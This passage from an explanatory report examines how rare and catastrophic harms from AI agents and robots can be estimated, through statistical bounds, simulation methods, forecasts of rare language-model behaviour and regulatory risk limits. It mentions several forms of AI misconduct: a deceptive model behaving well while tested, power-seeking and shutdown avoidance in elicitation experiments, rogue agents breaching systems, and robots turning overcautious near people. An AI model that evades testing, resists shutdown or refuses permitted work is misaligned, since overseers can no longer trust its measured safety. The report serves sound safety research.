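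After 1,000 missions without a catastrophe, the limit is 0.3%, which is 60 times the true frequency under policy C. On the running example's cost scale, catastrophes could still add up to 30 to the expected cost of each mission. To show that catastrophes occur in at most one mission in 100,000, an assessor would need 300,000 missions without one. If one occurred, the numerator would rise from 3 to 4.74, and the assessor would need 474,000 missions.

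The approximation is rough for small tests. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, with a safety layer that reviews the task, each action and each irreversible step. With this layer, four of the models caused no harm on 13 tasks with a physical robot. If each model attempted each task once, the exact 95% limit is 21%, while 3/n gives 23%. The limit applies to tasks like these, which Zhu and colleagues chose because they were hazardous.

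The same rule applies to OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, in which a monitor found no level 4 misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra. The 95% limit is 3/54,218, or about 0.006% of tasks. At that frequency, a million tasks would include about 55 such cases.

This limit assumes that the tasks were independent and came from the same mixture as future tasks. If they came in groups of ten near-copies, the test would contain only about 5,400 independent tasks and the limit would rise to 0.055%. The limit also assumes that the monitor would have caught any level 4 behaviour and that the model would behave the same way with real tools. If the monitor caught only half of such cases, the limit would double. OpenAI later added a warning to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

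### Intervals for each severity level

For a severity profile, the assessor needs an interval at each severity level. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a constant average rate. If the expected number of events is μ, the probability of k events is e^(−μ) μᵏ/k!. Setting the probability of zero events to 5% gives a μ of about 3, which matches the rule of three.

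Suppose a robot causes 40 minor events, 3 serious ones and no catastrophes in 10,000 missions. For the serious events, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.6, the μ at which three or more events would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 8.8, the μ at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The table converts the results to frequencies per 100,000 missions and uses the rule of three for catastrophes. The last column multiplies the intervals for minor, serious and catastrophic events by the running example's weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 respectively.

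| Level | Estimate | 95% interval | Possible weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 400 | 286 to 545 | 286 to 545 |
| Serious | 30 | 6 to 88 | about 600 to 8,800 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 300,000 |

The data give a fairly good estimate of how often minor harms occur, but nearly all the uncertainty in the weighted total comes from catastrophes, which nobody has observed. Reporting only the estimate of 3,400 would hide that uncertainty.

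Poisson intervals are too narrow when events come in clusters. Policy A causes minor events four at a time, so its count varies more than a Poisson count would, and the interval should be about 1.8 times as wide. A simple remedy is to calculate the interval for harmful missions and multiply both ends by four.

### How many miles a driverless car must drive

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar reasoning to driverless cars and concluded that demonstrating their safety by test-driving would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

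The calculation starts from the death rate for human drivers in America, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate its rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. If its rate equaled the human one, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

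Paddock said in Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars* that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety. Human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths on average over that distance, so a record with no deaths would be normal even for them.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the first calculation. But that calculation assumes no deaths, and at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. With exactly one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The human death rate on the streets where Waymo operates may also differ from the national average. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars have had about three serious crashes, which puts the upper end of the interval for their crash rate at about 0.03 per million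 miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

### What each measure needs from the data

An assessor can estimate the probability of harm knowing only whether harm occurred on each mission. Estimating the expected cost also requires the size of each loss, and a few rare, large losses can account for most of the average.

Suppose an agent causes a minor event, with a cost of 1, in 1% of missions and a catastrophe, with a cost of 10,000, in one mission in a million. About 9,900 missions are enough to estimate the probability of harm with a relative standard error of 10%. The two harms each contribute 0.01 to the expected cost, for a total of 0.02. The variance of the cost is about 100, nearly all of it from catastrophes, so the same precision for the mean requires

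n = 100/(0.01 × 0.02²) = 25 million missions

In 99% of tests with 10,000 missions, no catastrophe occurs and the measured cost is about 0.01, half the true value. Such a test could estimate the probability of harm fairly precisely but provide no useful information about most of the expected cost. CVaR, the average cost in the worst cases, can have the same problem because it may depend on a handful of missions.

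A severity profile still requires data, and estimating this agent's catastrophe frequency to the same precision would take about 100 million missions. But the profile would show an assessor which evidence is missing. With 10,000 missions, the assessor could report a frequency of about 1% for minor harm and between zero and 0.03% for catastrophes.

Discounting can reduce the number of runs needed by giving less weight to random variation in later costs. Suppose a robot has to learn which of two first actions causes less harm, and each of the next 1,000 steps adds an independent random cost with the same variance. With γ = 0.99, the variance of the total cost falls by a factor of about 20. If the first action affects harm only at step 10, discounting reduces that effect by about 10%, so the robot needs about a seventeenth as many runs to detect it.

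If the effect comes at step 500 instead, discounting shrinks it to 0.7% of its true size. The robot would then need over 1,000 times as many runs to detect the effect as it would without discounting. Even with unlimited runs, the robot would underestimate the effect by 99.3%.

### Making rare harm common in a simulator

A simulator allows an assessor to study catastrophes without waiting for them. In importance sampling, the assessor makes dangerous situations more common than they really are and then reduces the weight of each run to compensate. If p(x) is the real probability of trajectory x, q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, and h(x) is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, then

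Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × h(x)

The left side is the true probability of a catastrophe, and the right side is the average result in the altered simulation when each catastrophe counts as p(x)/q(x).

Suppose that under policy C a child runs in front of the robot in 0.1% of missions and the robot fails to stop in 5% of those cases. The assessor makes a child run in front of the robot in half of the simulated missions. This is 500 times the real frequency, so each resulting catastrophe counts as 1/500 of a catastrophe. Catastrophes now occur in 2.5% of runs, and the assessor can estimate their real probability to within 10% using 3,900 runs instead of 2 million.

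The method fails when the altered simulation omits an important cause of harm or makes it too rare. Suppose that half of policy C's catastrophes happen on icy ramps with no child nearby. The 3,900 runs would have only a 5% chance of including one, so the estimate would usually be about half the true probability. If one did occur, it would be weighted as nearly two catastrophes and push the estimate to more than ten times the true probability. The assessor must also know how often children really run out, since any error in that frequency causes an error in the estimate.

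Splitting works by breaking one rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a robot comes within two metres of a person in 5% of missions, then within half a metre in 5% of those, and then hits the person in 2% of those. The probability of a collision is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02, which is again policy C's 0.00005. The assessor estimates it as follows:

1. Run many missions and save the state of each one at the moment the robot comes within two metres.
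2. Restart many copies from the saved states, and save those in which the robot comes within half a metre.
3. Restart many copies from these new states and count the collisions.
4. Multiply the share of runs that succeeded at each stage.

If the copies were independent, about 8,700 runs at each stage, or 26,100 in total, would give a relative standard error of 10%. But copies from the same saved state share a history, so the assessor may need more runs.

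That shared history can also make the method fail. If collisions happen mainly when the brakes are faulty, and only one robot in 10,000 has faulty brakes, the first stage may include no such robots, and every later copy would then have working brakes. Splitting also misses harm that does not pass through the chosen stages, such as when a robot knocks over a shelf and injures someone in the next aisle.

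### Extrapolating from milder events

When neither tests nor simulations contain enough severe harm, assessors may extrapolate from milder events. Suppose that in 100,000 missions a robot has 1,000 impacts above 1 metre per second, 100 above 2 and 10 above 3. Extending the pattern suggests one impact above 4 metres per second. This estimate may be reasonable if all the impacts have the same cause, but if the faster ones come from a separate fault in the motor controller, their frequency can't be estimated from the milder ones.

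Soon after Kalra and Paddock's study appeared, the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested a similar shortcut in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016). Counting crashes instead of deaths would require only about a million miles. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes in driverless cars from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016), in a reply with the same title, said the result would hold only if the cars drove in the same range of conditions as human drivers, and in the same proportions.

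Bishop's method also requires about the same share of crashes to be fatal for both kinds of driver. A driverless car might avoid most scrapes in car parks but occasionally fail to recognise a pedestrian at speed. It would then have fewer crashes, but a larger share of them would be fatal. The running example is an extreme case, because extrapolating from minor events would rank policies A and C the wrong way round on catastrophes.

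### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A tester can learn more from each query to a language model by repeating it many times to estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures in much larger sets of queries.

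Jones and colleagues estimated each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the behavior being tested for. They defined Q(n) as the level that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, and assumed that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n. For example, suppose that Q(100) is 0.03% and Q(1,000) is 1.8%, so that −ln Q(n) falls from about 8 to 4. Under the power law, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in n, so Q(10,000) is about 14% and Q(100,000) about 37%. A small test might therefore contain no query that produces the behavior, even though a larger deployment would contain several that often do. They fitted the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in each test set, because the average query reveals little about the most dangerous ones.

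One test of this method used queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Given 100 to 1,000 queries, the method forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some were wrong by a factor of thousands. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

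Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when each query is asked once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

The chance of at least one harmful response can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

In a second experiment, a model received different job instructions and answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The aim was to forecast how often instructions in a larger set would make the harmful choice more likely than not, when none in the test set did. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, while the method that used all the data was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. The questions were artificial, and a model's choice of A or B may differ from what it would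 do as an agent.

The experiments support extrapolation to query sets up to 1,000 times as large as the test set. Jones and colleagues expected the method to extend further but had no larger set to check it against. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Real attackers adapt to the model, so their queries may become more dangerous as well as more numerous.

### Estimating risk from a model's internal structure

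The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has tried to estimate the frequency of catastrophic behaviour without finding an example of it. Developers often search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that such a search may miss extremely rare inputs. A deceptive model might also behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

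ARC proposes studying the calculations inside the model. In its example, a detector counts an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all unusually large. If each is large for one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability that all are large is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible number of tests could measure such a probability directly. But the estimate depends on independence, because if one hidden cause made all 20 large together, the probability would be 1%.

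ARC argues that even an imprecise estimate could be useful, because a model that deliberately causes harm would do so far more often than one that could do so only by accident. An estimator would still have to detect the hidden cause. At the time, ARC's methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested both approaches on the simpler problem of estimating how often a particular rare token, a word or part of a word, would be a small language model's most likely next output. Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the token. The other approach fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and extrapolated from that. Both methods did better than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

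Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often failed for the rarest tokens, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimate was zero when the search found no input that produced the token. They instead applied splitting to the activations, moving step by step towards those that would produce the token.

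Splitting was compared with Wu and Hilton's best activation method, which divides each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand activations give a million combinations, but the method treats the two parts as independent and tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare events. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because its errors were usually overestimates. Splitting was also biased, because it sampled activations from a fitted distribution that only approximated the real one.

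The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to a more basic goal, which its *ARC progress update* describes for 2025 as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks produce. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the conjecture behind this work, that a method based on a network's structure should be able to estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly outperform sampling for a simple type of network with wide layers and random, untrained settings. ARC acknowledges that this is a long way from the most advanced AI models, and the result gives no estimate of how often any deployed agent will cause a catastrophe.

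### Errors that more trials do not remove

Running more trials reduces the random variation in an estimate but leaves other errors unchanged. If a simulator makes the robot's brakes fail in 1% of emergencies when the true figure is 5%, ten million simulated missions will give a precise but wrong estimate of the risk. In learned simulators, small errors can also accumulate over a long trajectory.

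Wang and colleagues argue that a simulated test is better evidence when the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system under test. If an agent's learned model treats glass doors as open space, the agent will plan routes through them, and every route will appear safe to an assessor who uses the same model as the simulator.

Errors in judging harm can be just as serious. Let s be the share of harmful missions that a human or automated judge detects, and f the share of harmless missions that the judge wrongly flags. The measured frequency of harm is then

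ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose a judge detects 90% of policy C's catastrophes and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless missions. The measured frequency is then 0.1045%, about 21 times the true frequency, and assessing more missions does not correct the error. People can remove the false alarms by checking each flagged mission, but missed catastrophes are harder to find. If people check 1,000 unflagged missions and find no harm, the rate of harm among unflagged missions could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is far above policy C's total rate.

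A judge that detects every event can still distort a profile by misclassifying severity. If it records 1% of policy B's serious events as catastrophic, B will appear to cause four catastrophes per 100,000 missions, almost as many as C's five, and B's weighted total will rise from 40,000 to 79,600.

A test may also contain the wrong mixture of situations. Suppose a robot injures someone in 1% of missions through crowds and never anywhere else. If crowds appear in 1% of test missions but 10% of real ones, the test will understate the risk by a factor of ten. An assessor who knows how common each situation is in the test and in real use can measure the risk in each one separately and weight the results by their real shares, but only for situations that the test includes.

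Replaying real work is another way to get the mixture right. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach as the coding simulation described earlier to conversations with a previous OpenAI model. The forecasts can be checked against later use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method predicted the direction of changes correctly 92% of the time. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Such behaviour could still occur thousands of times in a billion messages.

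Old conversations may also be a poor guide to new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had not revealed these failures, and it paused access while it built new tests. For robots, Zhu and colleagues found that some AI models became overly cautious when people were near a physical robot but worked normally in similar simulated scenes. Testing in simulation could therefore give wrong estimates of both how much harm those robots cause and how much work they do.

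### The optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the route with the lowest estimated risk tends to underestimate that risk, as in the earlier example of ten routes. The same bias affects anyone who chooses the option with the best estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler called it the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper of the same name. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate is too favorable by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average error rises to 1.54.

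Suppose a developer tests 20 policies for 1,000 missions each, and each policy has the same true risk as policy B, a 0.4% chance of a serious event per mission. Each policy causes four such events on average, but there is an 85% chance that at least one of the 20 causes one or none. If the developer picks that policy and reports its result, the reported risk will be at most a quarter of the true risk.

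A fresh test of the chosen policy removes this bias if the developer does not keep testing new policies until one passes. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with what was known beforehand. If earlier policies caused about four serious events per 1,000 missions, and the developer gives that experience the same weight as the new test, a policy with one event in 1,000 test missions would get an estimate of (4 + 1)/2,000, or 0.25%, instead of 0.1%.

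More simulated trials reduce only the random error in a planning agent's estimates. If the agent's model is wrong about some routes, its estimates for those routes stay biased however many trials it runs. Tests in the real environment can reveal this bias, but they may not include rare catastrophes.

Training a model to reduce its estimated risk could produce the same bias on a much larger scale. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated frequency of catastrophe is acceptably small. Training searches through a huge number of possible models, and some may have a low estimate only because the estimate is wrong. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate even when training, in effect, selects for its errors.

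## Comparing what the measures say

Each of the three policies in the running example is the safest by one of the measures:

| Measure | A | B | C | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per mission, undiscounted | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Probability of any harm in a mission | 20% | 0.4% | 0.005% | C |
| Catastrophic, serious and minor events per 100,000 missions, in strict order of priority | 0, 0, 80,000 | 0, 400, 0 | 5, 0, 0 | A |

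All three rankings are correct, because the first is based on the average harm per mission, the second on how often anything goes wrong, and the third on how often the gravest harm occurs. Other severity weights or a discount factor could change the winner in the first row, but they could not make all three rankings the same, since the second ignores severity and the third gives priority to the gravest harm.

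### Who has reason to use each measure

An operator that pays for all the damage its robots cause will want to know the expected cost. If one unit of cost is $100, the average bill for 100,000 missions is $8 million under policy A, $4 million under B and $5 million under C. The average is a poor guide for a small operator if one large bill would bankrupt it. A firm that runs 1,000 missions under policy C has an average bill of $50,000, but a 95% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of paying at least $1 million.

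An insurer takes on many such bills, so it starts from the expected cost when it sets a premium, but it must also hold enough money for a very bad year. It has no past claims for harms that have never happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

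A regulator has more reason to look at each severity level separately. It may leave the operator and its customers to deal with scuffed walls, but the people killed often had no say in the decision to use the robot.

People near the robot want to know how likely they are to be hurt, and none of the measures in the table gives that figure. Suppose each of policy B's 400 serious events per 100,000 missions injures one person. If the 100,000 missions are spread over a city of a million people, the average risk is 0.04% per person. If they take place in a hospital with 800 patients and staff, there is one injury for every two people. For this reason, many regulators set one limit on the risk to an individual and another on accidents that kill groups of people (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). US nuclear regulators apply the individual limit to people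 within one mile of a power plant and the group limit to the population within 50 miles.

These interests can also conflict over how the agent should treat risk. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes the interests of users, developers and society. Users may want an agent that takes the same risks they would, developers may be legally liable for a reckless agent, and society may want to restrict what either group can choose.

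### What one measure reveals about another

A limit on the mean also limits how often large costs can occur. If Z is the total cost of a mission and z is any positive number, Markov's inequality gives

P(Z ≥ z) ≤ E[Z]/z

The inequality holds for any nonnegative cost because missions with a cost of at least z contribute at least z × P(Z ≥ z) to the average cost, and the other missions cannot contribute less than zero.

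Policy B has an expected cost of 0.4, so at most 0.4/10,000 of its missions, or four in 100,000, can have a cost of 10,000. The true number is zero, but someone who knew only the expected cost could not rule out four catastrophes per 100,000 missions. To guarantee at most one by limiting expected cost alone, a designer would need a budget of 0.1 per mission. That would exclude all three policies, including the two that never cause catastrophes. Guaranteeing at most one catastrophe per billion missions would need a budget of 0.00001, which allows only one minor event per 100,000 missions.

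A limit on the probability of harm restricts the mean only if there is a maximum cost per mission. If harm occurs with probability at most p and no mission can cost more than M, then

E[Z] ≤ pM

For policy C, this gives 0.00005 × 10,000 = 0.5, its exact expected cost. Without a maximum, the expected cost can be any size, even if the probability of harm is very low. An agent that causes harm in only one mission in 100,000 has a higher expected cost than policy A if each harm costs more than 80,000. The damage a slow, light robot can do in one mission may have a natural maximum, but a maximum is much harder to find for a software agent that can reach millions of computers.

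Readers can calculate the mean from a severity profile and a set of weights, but they cannot work backwards to the profile, because one equation is not enough to solve for three unknown frequencies. If a developer published the mean under three suitably different sets of weights, readers could solve for the frequencies, but publishing the frequencies themselves would be simpler.

The profile does not determine the probability of harm either. Policy A's 80,000 minor events per 100,000 missions could come from one event in each of 80,000 missions or four in each of 20,000. If no mission can have more than four events, the probability of harm is between 20% and 80%. An assessor who publishes a profile should therefore also publish the share of missions with any harm.

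### When the measures agree

The measures always rank agents the same way if there is only one severity level, no mission has more than one harmful event and nobody discounts later harm. If p is the probability of harm and each harmful event costs w, the expected cost is wp and the frequency of harm is p, so every measure ranks the agents by p. A drone whose only possible harm is a crash that ends the flight nearly meets these conditions.

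Policies B and C show the effect of having more than one severity level. The condition on the number of events also matters. An agent that causes four minor events in 20% of missions has a lower probability of harm than one that causes a single minor event in 30%, but a higher expected cost (0.8 versus 0.3). Discounting can reverse a ranking even when the harms are identical. With γ = 0.99, a harm at step 100 in 0.5% of missions has a lower expected discounted cost than the same harm at step 1 in 0.4%.

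The measures can also rank two agents the same way when there are several severity levels. Suppose no mission has more than one event, and agent A's exceedance curve is never above agent B's. Then A does at least as well as B on the probability of harm, on strict priority, and on undiscounted expected cost with any weights that increase with severity.

### From one mission to a fleet

Under policy C, 99.995% of missions end without harm, but a fleet that runs a million missions a year will cause about 50 catastrophes, or roughly one a week. To limit the average to one a year, a regulator would have to allow at most one catastrophe per million missions, a fiftieth of policy C's rate. If the fleet grew to ten million missions a year, the limit would have to fall to one per ten million.

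The same reasoning applies to the types of accident that a limit covers. Koessler and colleagues note that a narrower limit should be stricter, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. American rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total allowance hardly changed, but a launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and no other risk would fail the old rules and pass the new one.

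Expected totals do not depend on whether accidents happen together, but the chance of a disaster does. Suppose that each new version of a robot's software has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes 0.5% of missions end in catastrophe, and that versions without the flaw never cause one. Before anyone knows whether a version has the flaw, the probability of catastrophe per mission is 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, the same as for policy C. Over a million missions with one version, the results are very different:

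| | Independent missions | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophes | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of no catastrophes | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance of more than 100 | less than one in a billion | 1% |
| Typical number in a bad case | 60 to 70 | about 5,000 |

A regulator who limited the chance of any catastrophe across the fleet would prefer the shared flaw, while an insurer would much prefer independent accidents. Markov's inequality applies in both cases because it does not assume independence. With an average of 50 catastrophes, the chance of 4,800 or more is at most 50/4,800, or just over 1%. With the shared flaw, the chance is almost that high.

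The comparison assumes that the fleet keeps running whatever happens. If the operator recalled the flawed version after 10,000 missions, there would be about 50 catastrophes instead of 5,000, and the average over all versions would fall from 50 to 0.5. A flaw that is detected early may therefore be easier to control than scattered accidents with no common cause. A recall would come too late if the flaw affected every robot on the same day.

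Copies of a software agent are especially likely to share flaws. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that rogue agents from four AI companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year. We can't tell from that number how many separate causes there were, but it would be unwise to treat breaches by the same model as independent accidents. Wang and colleagues describe a related danger inside a single agent, where the parts that predict, choose and evaluate actions may share data and so fail together.

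### Who sets the limits

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators choose an acceptable level of risk in three main ways: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, or comparing costs with benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries. Many set the acceptable risk of death for an individual at one in a million a year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and industry. This range suggests that regulators agree less about disasters than about individual risk.

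Many industries set two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one needs no further reduction. Between them, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For members of the public near British nuclear plants, the limits are an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Suppose each catastrophe under policy C kills the person the robot is serving. Someone it serves once a year then has an annual risk of 1 in 20,000, which is between the two limits. Someone it serves every day has an annual risk of about 1.8%, far above the upper limit.

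Some limits also reflect a special aversion to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for accidents that kill ten people is one in 100,000 a year, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes the permitted probability 100 times smaller.

Koessler and colleagues wanted developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, to set similar limits on the probability and severity of harm. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for these limits alone to determine whether a company may train or release a model. They recommended using the limits to help set capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. They thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set risk limits, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the companies.

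Since then, developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds without the risk limits behind them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety policies of 12 companies and found that none stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both severity and probability. Some gave only a severity. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm was much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If each company considers the human harm and the financial loss in its definition equally bad, xAI values a death at about $10 million and OpenAI values a death or grave injury at roughly $100 million. Neither threshold includes how often the company would accept such an event, so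 neither can settle whether an agent like policy C is acceptable.

OpenAI recently made a decision about GPT-6 Astra based on its capability. *Path to Astra* places the model at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding led to stronger safeguards, but it is not an estimate of how often Astra would cause harm. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had begun to rewrite its safety framework in August, after Astra came close to the threshold. Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in a company setting a limit before it knows the result. Changing the rules when a model is near the limit weakens that advantage, although a rewrite may make the rules stricter. Stelling and colleagues found that some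 earlier revisions at AI companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

Developers also often judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a baseline, such as a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that the total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. For example, if each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline.

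Lawmakers have so far left most of these choices to companies. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Anderljung helped draft as a vice-chair, commits signatories to state what risk they will accept and to decide on that basis whether to proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies may choose the level of acceptable risk themselves but must define measurable tiers in advance. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is unclear. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as a path towards self-regulation.

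Some frontier AI laws define a critical incident or risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill with the same figures. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Смерть 50 людей чи мільярд збитків*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk of such harm was foreseeable and imminent. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) object that the proposal lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. Any numerical limit on deaths allows some deaths, so the stronger part of this objection is about who chooses the number. The bill also doesn't specify how probable a harm must be to count as foreseeable and imminent. Other critics complain that the threshold ignores smaller harms that agents already cause, such as hacking websites.

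### Better figures without better safety

Once a limit affects what an operator may do, the operator has a reason to improve the figure by the cheapest means available. Suppose policy B has run 100,000 missions and seriously injured 400 people. The operator can change its reported results without preventing any of these injuries:

| Change to the report | Expected cost per mission | Probability of any harm | Serious events per 100,000 missions |
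|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4% | 400 |
| Add 300,000 harmless missions | 0.1 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Count each mission as ten | 0.04 | 0.04% | 40 |
| Record half the serious events as minor | 0.202 | 0.4% | 200 |

The extra missions might be trips across an empty warehouse. They would lower every rate, even though people in the original places are in as much danger as before. Reporting each type of mission separately, along with the total number of injuries, would show that the rates fell only because safe missions were added.

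Splitting missions lowers every rate per mission but does not change the expected cost per hour or per step. Splitting may also change how the agent behaves, because a planner with a limit on any harm during a mission gets a new allowance with each mission, just as it does when it replans with a fresh limit.

Merging missions can help an operator meet a limit on the number of harmful missions per day. If every five missions under policy A become one long mission, 67% of the long missions involve harm, which is one harmful mission for every 7.4 original missions instead of one for every five. The number of minor events stays the same, so merging would not help the operator meet a limit on events per day.

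Misclassifying severity changes the expected cost and the profile but does not change the probability of any harm, unless the operator records some harmful events as harmless. Industrial safety has long had this problem. Paiva and Tewari (2022), in *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches*, explain that employers traditionally grade an injury by the medical treatment it received, which tends to overlook less severe injuries. An employer could then improve its record by giving first aid to someone who needs a doctor. Paiva and Tewari prefer to rate both the actual and the potential harm of each event on a scale from 0 to 5. A near miss scores 0 for actual harm but may score 4 (one death) or 5 (several deaths) for potential harm.

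Splitting a large harm into smaller ones can also keep it below a severity threshold. Ten linked cyberattacks that each injure 40 people would injure 400 in total, but none would cross a threshold of 50 injuries unless the assessor counted them as one event. The law or safety policy should therefore define when several harms count as one incident.

Operators can also manipulate the estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that uncertainty about AI risk makes this easy to disguise. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Companies could also ask different people to estimate each step towards a disaster, so that no single assessor can easily manipulate the final result.

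### One number or several

Choosing between two agents means ranking them, and a single number makes the trade-offs explicit. It can also help people direct safety work to where it does the most good. Koessler and colleagues point out that if a company measures the harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, it can hold both to the same standard. With separate scales, it might spend heavily on reducing one while tolerating much more harm from the other.

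Using a single number also gives developers less opportunity to pick a favourable result. Suppose two agents are equally safe and an assessor compares them on five measures, each equally likely to favour either agent. If the results are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one favours a given developer's agent, so a developer who could choose which measure to advertise would nearly always have a good result to report.

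The case for reporting several numbers is strongest when people disagree about the weights or when the evidence is much better for some harms than for others. Separate figures keep a guess about catastrophes from distorting a good estimate of minor harm. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators usually limit deaths at several combinations of probability and severity instead of using one expected value.

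*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that produces both. Assessors place each risk in broad bands of probability and severity, record their reasons, and combine the results in a report card. The broad bands suit the poor evidence, but they make the combined figure very rough. If the probability of a harm is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and its cost is between 10,000 and 100,000, the expected cost is between 0.1 and 10. The expected costs of all three policies in the running example fall within that range.

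An organisation that needs a single ranking can still publish the full profile, the exposure and the share of missions with harm. If it also fixes its weights and its limit on catastrophes before the tests begin, it cannot adjust them to suit the results.
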